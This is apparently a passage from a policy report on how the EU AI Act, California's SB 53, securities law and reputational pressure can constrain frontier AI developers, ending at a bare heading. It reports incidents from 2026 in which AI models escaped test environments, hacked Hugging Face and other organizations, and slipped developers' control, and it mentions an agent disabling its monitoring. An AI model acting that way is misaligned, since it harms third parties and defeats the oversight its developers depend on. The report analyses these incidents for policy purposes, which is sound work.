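The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, a power that is not in Articles 91 to 93. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. The measures can include preventing a model from going on the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence supports one at first sight.

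This would be the closest any regulator in the three jurisdictions could come to blocking a frontier model before release. But its legal basis looks open to challenge. The Act required the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and a developer could argue that an emergency ban on a product is neither. The Commission could answer that its power to recall models would be much weaker if it always had to wait until a model was released. The Commission is not publicly known to have used the emergency power, so no court has considered it.

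### How the Commission sets a fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant provisions of the Act, fails to answer a request properly, disregards a measure requested under Article 93 or refuses access for an evaluation. The Commission must show at least negligence, which makes its task a little harder than the California attorney general's, since SB 53 has no such condition for breaking a framework. But a company that skipped a test it had promised in writing would find it difficult to deny negligence.

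The Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can see the documents the Commission relied on. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the case file without redactions, provided they don't share it with the company.

When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account commitments the company made in the code of practice, but the Act does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. The Commission might reduce the fine for a signatory that mostly kept its commitments and be harsher on one that knowingly broke them.

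The maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is large enough to outweigh what most developers would gain from an early release. Article 101 is less clear about a company that pays the fine and continues the violation. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the daily or weekly charge that EU law often uses against continued non-compliance, but only in the sentence on how to set the amount. The article does not specify when the Commission can impose one.

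A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel it, reduce it or increase it. The risk of an increase slightly discourages hopeless appeals. The Court can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, so a developer could contest a request for access to its model without waiting for a fine.

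The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach that period starts on the day the breach ends. California's attorney general may have only one year to seek a penalty under SB 53. Each request for information or access restarts the Commission's five years, up to a limit of ten years, which court proceedings can extend. The AI Office can therefore spend a year talking to a developer and still leave the Commission time to impose a fine.

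### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026 as planned, a week after the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, by 12 or 16 months, but rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted in May that the planned delay would not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

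The amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Systems for law enforcement and border control are among the exceptions. The same office can therefore examine both ChatGPT and the model it runs on.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to confirm which of their models are already subject to enforcement and to document their reasoning. This transition period makes little difference to the most dangerous models, because developers released all of the current leading models after the cut-off.

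The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

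The Commission then sharpened its language. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

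In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about two of the summer's incidents: the Hugging Face breach, and a case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the original news report. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

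By early December, the Commission was not publicly known to have evaluated a model under Article 92, requested a measure under Article 93 or opened proceedings for a fine. Legally, the AI Office is still only asking questions, although news outlets have called its inquiries an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal answer to some of those questions. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers are contesting the point.

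The argument for the companies rests on the Act's definitions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates models that a provider places on the EU market and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. An unreleased model that a company is testing internally appears to fit this exclusion exactly.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's "development", a word that would add little if the duties concerned only what happens after release. The duty to notify the Commission of a model still in development supports the same reading. The companies might answer that these provisions require them to prepare for a release, and don't apply to a model they never release.

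The details of the Hugging Face breach probably help the Commission. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If a version was available in Europe by the time of the attack, OpenAI could hardly call it a prototype. It could still argue that the version under test, with its safety filters off, was not the one on sale. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. The exclusion better fits the other, more capable model involved, which was unreleased.

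Another difficulty is that the attack happened in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, so OpenAI would object to a penalty that didn't apply at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case against conduct that continued after 2 August, such as failing to report an incident or to repair known weaknesses in a test environment.

The dispute matters more for future incidents than for this one. If the companies are right, an attack carried out entirely by an unreleased model might fall outside the Act, even if it hit a European hospital. Some of the worst accidents are likely to happen in tests before release, so this would be a serious gap. The EU could close it by amending the exclusion, but the July 2026 amendments came too early to take the breach into account.

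### Staff, trade and a preference for talking

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36. These people must read answers from dozens of companies, review model reports, follow up on incidents and prepare evaluations.

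The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all went to the two teams, their total staff would rise from 72 to 110. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, but the comparison suggests that the AI Office is well short of the staff outside specialists think it needs.

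Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies building the most capable models. That would make its small staff less of a handicap. Sending a questionnaire to dozens of companies is a sensible way to find out which ones have done the basic work, but it could take up much of the time needed for a serious evaluation of one model.

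The AI Office's preference for cooperation is more deliberate. The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and said this would not change in August. Mätzler, whose firm is the EU representative of some providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

Informal talks with developers have advantages. A developer's engineers can explain in an afternoon a problem that lawyers would dispute for months, and the AI Office learns how the companies work without having to prove anything. An informal request to add a safeguard may also take effect sooner than a formal one. But outsiders can't tell whether any of this is happening. If the AI Office privately persuaded a developer to delay a model, other companies would learn nothing about what the Act requires, and the public wouldn't know that the office had acted.

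Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Researchers and campaigners had made a similar appeal in a letter before the powers began. Touzet, whose organization was among those behind the letter, said the first three to six months, the last of which ends in early February 2027, would probably "set the tone for years".

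The AI Office responded to the breach sooner than California did but has gone less far. It sent its first requests five weeks before Bonta served his subpoena. Bonta then sued, and his complaint publicly disclosed that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. OpenAI's answers to the AI Office may be just as revealing, but they are confidential, so they put no pressure on the company unless the Commission acts on them.

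Pressure from Washington could discourage the AI Office from acting. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading frontier developers are American, and the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicted that the new powers could add to existing tensions.

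The Commission went ahead with a large fine on Google, an American company, which is evidence against the strongest version of this worry. Recalling a leading American model would be a much bigger provocation, though, and would also take a useful product away from European businesses. Trade pressure is therefore unlikely to stop the AI Office from asking questions, but it could well affect whether the Commission requests a withdrawal or how large a fine it chooses.

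The Commission's powers are strong enough on paper that a developer has to take its questions seriously. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach suggests that the Act already elicits information that SB 53 doesn't. The Commission's ability to go further depends most on whether it can evaluate a frontier model, because it must do so before it can request new safeguards for a systemic risk. A first evaluation under Article 92 would be better evidence of the AI Office's strength than another warning about recalls.

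## How far reputational pressure reaches

Customers, investors and journalists can react to the frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 makes developers publish, but not to confidential answers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested, argues that publishing such information helps consumers, the public and lawmakers make better-informed decisions, and so makes companies more accountable (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

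That only happens if someone who can reward or punish the developer reads and understands the document. The developer must also care enough about the consequences to change course. In the earlier example, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue gained about $50 million by skipping a promised test. Losing 0.1% of its sales for a year would cancel that gain. Customers could therefore deter the company far more easily than the attorney general can, if enough of them noticed the missing test and cared about it.

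### Evidence from older disclosure laws

The best-known success is the Toxics Release Inventory, which the US Congress created in 1986. Factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures, but the law sets no limit on releases. Reported releases fell 43% over the first eleven years. The economist James Hamilton found that companies' share prices dropped when the first figures came out in 1989. Later research found that the companies whose share prices dropped most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

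It is hard to tell how much of the fall in pollution was due to publicity. Factories report their own releases, and other pollution rules applied at the same time. Investors may have sold shares because they expected fines and clean-up bills, whatever the public thought of the polluters.

House prices give conflicting evidence about whether neighbours noticed the pollution figures. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* found that the first figures had no significant effect on prices, and ruled out a rise of more than 0.5% where reported pollution later fell sharply. *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that median prices fell by 2 to 3% in affected areas after the inventory expanded in 1998 to include fossil-fuel power plants and other industries. Residents may have found it easier to grasp that the local power plant was a major polluter than to interpret a list of chemicals.

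Restaurant hygiene grades are much simpler. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a card with a letter grade from their latest inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in a 2003 study that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A raised revenue by about 5%. They also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

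The result for illness is now in doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that it did not hold up with better data and methods. Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history in the years before grading began, so illness would probably have fallen anyway. *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, by the same researchers, found a similar fall in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply, but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The evidence that grades influenced diners and inspection scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced hospital admissions.

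The presentation of a disclosure can matter as much as its content. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, when the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants compared with the rest. A prominent alert on the worst-scoring restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

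Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 is a less encouraging precedent. It requires large businesses to publish a yearly statement on what they are doing about forced labour in their operations and supply chains, and a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. Lawmakers expected consumers and campaigners to hold companies to account, according to *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act*, by New, Smit and colleagues. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Modern Slavery Act Five Years of Reporting* (2021), based on about 16,000 statements, found no significant improvement in most companies' policies, practice or performance. Two in five companies persistently failed to comply, and none faced an injunction or penalty for failing to report.

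The Financial Reporting Council, a UK regulator, reviewed the statements and called them "largely descriptive and superficial". It considered only a third of them clear and easy to read, according to Latham & Watkins' *Report Identifies Weaknesses in UK Companies' Modern Slavery Act Statements* (2022). The research centre Modern Slavery PEC found that the statements had become longer and more sophisticated, but found no evidence that companies were doing more as a result.

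Restaurant grades had several advantages over modern slavery statements. A diner can understand a letter grade at a glance, compare it with the one next door and eat there instead. She also has a selfish reason to do so, because she could get food poisoning. A shopper who reads a modern slavery statement has to interpret pages of prose about harm to strangers, and can't easily check any of it.

Frontier AI developers' customers are in much the same position as that shopper. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon or breaks into a hospital's computers, most of the victims won't be its paying customers. SB 53 is stronger than section 54 because it penalizes a company that breaks its own plan. But both laws let companies decide how much to promise, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the letter in the window.

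### Whether readers can follow the documents

A customer would struggle to compare developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that adopted all the best practices already in use among its peers would score only 52%.

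Readers also have to notice when a framework changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Eight of the revisions came with some explanation from the developer. For 64% of the material changes in those eight, the explanation failed to identify which commitment had changed and in what direction. Even when mentioning the general kind of commitment was enough to count, 30% of the changes went unmentioned.

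Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated a promise, and that developers were less likely to point out a weakening than a strengthening. Google DeepMind, for instance, had described one danger threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the number and the dates, but the company's announcement said it had sharpened its thresholds.

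SB 53's duty to justify material changes doesn't seem to have helped so far. Developers failed to identify 60% of changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference. Language models also did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. When two other models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about how fully a developer had announced a change, but the overall pattern remained.

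Developers could fix this problem with little effort by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic did so for five of the seven revisions of its main safety policy that Zhu examined, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Anthropic's explanation of that revision did not clearly identify 58 of its 86 material changes. Zhu would require developers to list every material change and its direction. California could add this requirement to the existing duty without telling any company what its framework must contain.

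Independent rankings are meant to spare other people from reading each company's disclosures themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but most companies that appeared in both editions also scored lower, including Meta, down 29 points, and OpenAI, down 14.

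Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of this ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. The top three, led by IBM with 95 points, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for more documentation than consumers do. If this is right, a ranking can embarrass a company into meeting the industry's usual standard but won't do much to raise it.

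The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to a restaurant grade. A panel of seven experts gives each of nine companies a letter grade, using 37 indicators, and the institute describes the aim as "reputational pressure". In the summer edition, Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, level with Google DeepMind, while Meta rose to a D+ and xAI fell from a D to an F.

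The same edition criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development when a model approached a danger threshold. The grades these companies received in earlier editions had not prevented this. Bad publicity might still have stopped them from going further, but nobody can observe whether it did.

The grades are easy to understand but debatable. Panel members choose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and their individual grades are confidential. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organized, so a company could fairly complain that it loses marks for disagreeing with the institute. The index also appears only twice a year. Evidence collection for the summer edition ended on 3 June, so anyone who consulted it after the Hugging Face breach in July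 saw a grade for OpenAI that did not reflect the attack.

### What customers did after the breach

Some experts expected the breach to drive customers away. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, called it a "total loss of trust moment" and asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*).

Spending records show no such exodus. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks which AI developers its American business customers pay. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* gives the May figures, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) compares August with July. The October figures are in Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

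| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May | 39% | 41% |
| July, when OpenAI disclosed the breach | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

OpenAI's share barely moved in August and was slightly higher by October, and its revenue kept growing in the third quarter. OpenAI might have grown faster without the breach. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology companies and exclude many large corporations, and a business that halved its spending on OpenAI would still count as a customer. Even so, the data make a large boycott by businesses unlikely.

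These customers can easily change providers. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian reports that 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in the year, up from 8% a year before. A business with both subscriptions can move work from one to the other in an afternoon. Companies mostly switch when a better or cheaper model comes out. But according to TechCentral.ie, Kharazian attributed the weak demand for Anthropic's Fable model to its rules on storing data as well as its price. Anthropic had drawn criticism for telling users that it would keep their data for 30 days. Customers evidently do react to a disclosure when it describes a risk to them.

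Consumers may also react to a simple moral issue, such as a military contract, that they can judge without reading a system card. After OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in March, a boycott called QuitGPT claimed millions of supporters, and ChatGPT's market share later fell below half for the first time, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT loses majority market share for first time as rivals grow*. But OpenAI had also put advertisements in ChatGPT and closed its video app, and its competitors had improved, so the boycott may explain only a little of the decline.

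### Employees, journalists and lawmakers

A developer's own researchers can understand a safety framework without help and can usually find another job, which gives them power over the company. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. But they were defending a popular boss, and a disputed safeguard is unlikely to unite a company's staff in the same way.

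Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to protect the company's image. When the breach became news, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make many of its staff rich. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to a former employee, friends still at the company had become reluctant to talk about the breach and OpenAI had probably told them not to.

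Press attention got results sooner. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that executives at other AI companies publicly demanded a fuller account within days of OpenAI's announcement. On 5 August, two OpenAI employees gave a detailed talk at a security conference, and the video spread widely. They said the company had reviewed more than 7 billion logs and used 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. Experts told Forlini that this computing was worth $4 million to $15 million, most likely about $7 million. OpenAI may have covered this from its existing research budget, but even the low estimate is four times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

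In August, OpenAI also announced new security protocols and a two-week pause in training, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). SB 53 does not let officials order such a pause.

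Reputation was probably only one of the reasons OpenAI slowed its model launches. According to MLex's *OpenAI to slow launch of new AI models after Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the cybersecurity risks of developing and testing its models, including early signs that an upcoming model might be critically dangerous. Its safety policy called for stronger controls on such a model, and the company could expect investigations and lawsuits. Its engineers may simply have been alarmed by what they found.

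Lawmakers can respond more strongly than any other reader because they can change the law. Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois acts, tried persuasion first. On 4 September they asked leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of AI development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the pact wouldn't replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

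Companies are more likely to agree to a request like this if they expect refusal to lead to a law. The threat of new rules may have contributed to OpenAI's call to strengthen SB 53, since a company that supports a bill early can help shape it. Publicity can therefore influence developers through politics even if they lose no customers. But this takes time, and lawmakers may lose interest once the headlines fade.

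### Investors and securities law

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about the risks to its business. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to them (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and that its models may improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

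A false statement in a prospectus can cost a company far more than one in a transparency report. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus misstated or left out a material fact. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, and the company has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception. Suppose a developer sold $50 billion of shares with a prospectus that said it tested every model for biological-weapons risks, when it had skipped a test. If the news pushed the shares 10% below the offering price, investors could claim up to $5 billion, or 5,000 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The company could reduce that sum by showing something else caused part of the fall.

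Investors can also sue over misleading statements the company makes after the offering, such as in a system card or blog post, but they then have to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about the truth. SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta are already publicly traded, so this part of the law applies to most of the largest American developers or soon will.

Long lists of warnings give companies some protection, because an investor can't easily complain about a danger that the prospectus described. But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on this theory. Google had found a flaw that exposed users' data, but Alphabet had left its risk warnings unchanged. An AI developer could face the same argument if it warned that its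 models might escape a test environment when it knew that they already had.

Securities law only compensates investors for their losses, so it does nothing about a danger that doesn't affect the share price. Investors might even welcome hearing that a developer had skipped a slow test and beaten a rival to market. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. SB 53's transparency report is a modest version of that idea, but a developer has much less to lose from errors in it than from errors in a prospectus.

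It is also unclear how much investors care about safety for its own sake. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in July, so it had no share price that could fall. Kharazian writes that investors punished SpaceX's AI business after the Democrats won November's elections, because of Elon Musk's ties to the Trump administration. They were apparently reacting to politics, four months after the business received an F for safety.

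### Whether candour pays

The best evidence for reputational pressure is that companies have revealed failures that no law required them to make public. KQED reported that the day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic then searched its records and found three cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems. Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack on its systems, so OpenAI might have expected to be found out. Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive because the company was under less immediate pressure.

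Forlini reports that many people praised OpenAI for its openness. Kahn and Forlini point out that such an admission is also a subtle boast, since only a very capable model could hack another company on its own. A developer may therefore find it easier to admit that its model is dangerously capable than to admit that nobody was monitoring the logs. OpenAI's disclosures were also incomplete, as its later answers to California's attorney general showed.

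Disclosing incidents has also exposed developers to investigation and litigation. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office questioned both about their incidents, and California quoted OpenAI's own October report in its lawsuit. When KQED covered the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Their rivals may have had no such failures or may not have disclosed them.

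Since 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, have been able to choose at each inspection whether to receive a letter grade, and many with good hygiene have declined. This weakens the theory that silence should look suspicious because a company with a clean record would want to advertise it. If diners can't infer much from a missing grade, AI customers have little chance of interpreting a missing incident report.

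Rivals with worse safety records can still grow. SpaceX's AI business gained more new customers on Ramp in October than OpenAI or Anthropic, and its share of businesses rose 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. Kharazian credits its coding tools, a popular consumer agent and ample computing power, so there is no sign that it gained from its competitors' disclosures. Anthropic also disclosed incidents, has the highest safety grade and still leads the market. Customers don't appear to have punished OpenAI or Anthropic for their disclosures, but regulators have given both reasons to be more careful about what they report next time.

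## Constitutional challenges and federal preemption

A developer has less reason to fear a penalty if a court might strike down the law that authorizes it. In the earlier example, a one-in-four chance of a $1 million fine had an expected cost of $250,000. If the developer also thought there was a 40% chance that a court would strike down SB 53, the expected cost would drop to $150,000.

No lawsuit challenging SB 53 or the RAISE Act is publicly known as of early December 2026. But a developer could wait until the attorney general seeks a penalty and then argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional. The first case to enforce SB 53 would therefore risk having the law struck down, which may be another reason why Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws.

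A lawsuit can also weaken enforcement before any judge rules. In April 2026 xAI challenged a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a developer could soon bring a similar challenge there.

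### When a state can make a company speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act raise this problem because they make developers publish frameworks and transparency reports. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

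- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what a speaker says. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- *Central Hudson* review applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, the easiest to pass, covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

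Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most laws requiring businesses to disclose facts, and it is the easiest test for such laws to pass. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic. Companies have since had more success in arguing that a disclosure is too controversial for the test to apply.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took this further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and the state published the reports. The trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals court held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement,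 but suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

### The training-data case

A closer comparison is AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to do so. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his ruling. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet, and wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", though not a likelihood.

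The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal over AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law, on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. It also argues that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, argued for a less demanding test in its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The law remains in force in the meantime.

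SB 53 is easier to defend than AB 2013 in some respects. It lets developers redact trade secrets, and the state's interest in preventing mass deaths, which SB 53 serves, is stronger than its interest in helping people choose a chatbot. The framework it requires is also the company's own plan in its own words, much like the existing policies that the *X Corp.* judges thought a state could make a company disclose.

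But complying with SB 53 takes more judgement than listing datasets. A developer must explain which capabilities could become catastrophic and how likely its precautions are to work, and experts disagree about both. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. California can reply that those laws required companies to repeat a warning they didn't believe, whereas SB 53 lets a developer write in its framework that it considers a danger remote.

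The link to commerce is also weaker. Bernal relied on the value of training data to people choosing a model, but a report on biological weapons mainly concerns harm to people who never bought the model. The release date and intended uses in a transparency report look fairly safe under any of the three tests, but the risk assessments look vulnerable if the Ninth Circuit rules broadly for xAI.

SB 53 is severable, so a court could strike down the duty to write and publish a framework and leave the other duties in place. The ban on misleading statements would probably survive, since the First Amendment gives misleading commercial speech little protection. But losing the framework duty would weaken the rest of the act, because the attorney general can penalize a developer for breaking its framework only if it has one, and a developer no longer required to have one could withdraw it.

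### Confidential reports

Companies submit incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state in confidence, so these requirements don't force them to address the public. That helps California's case, but confidential reports can still raise First Amendment issues. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a law that required online businesses to assess the risks their services posed to children and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The state had to keep the assessments confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to "opine on" the risk of harmful content and mitigate it.

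An incident report under SB 53 is much more factual than the assessments in *NetChoice*, and resembles the accident reports that governments require from many industries. SB 53's internal-use summaries are closer to those assessments, because the developer has to characterize a risk. But the *NetChoice* assessments concerned what children could read and see online, so the law pressured companies to restrict other people's speech. A summary about an AI agent that disables its monitoring software creates little of that pressure.

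### Whether one state can regulate development elsewhere

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the federal government to argue that New York's standards would effectively dictate how a developer manages its model worldwide. The argument has some force, because a company can't easily train one version of a model for New York and another for Texas.

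*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it harder to challenge a state AI law on the ground that it controls business practices in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farms in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The Supreme Court let the ban stand and rejected the idea that such control makes a state law almost automatically invalid.

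The pork law applied only to sales in California, but SB 53 has no such limit. A company that trained a model in Tennessee and never did business in California would have a good argument that California couldn't regulate it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could hardly make that argument, because they have their headquarters in California. New York's law requires some link to the state, so it is less vulnerable to this challenge.

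A developer could still argue that a state law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefit. This would be difficult to show while the state laws are so similar, because a company can use nearly the same framework for each and meet the shortest reporting deadline. The argument would be stronger if several states required different safety tests for the same model.

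### The executive order and its task force

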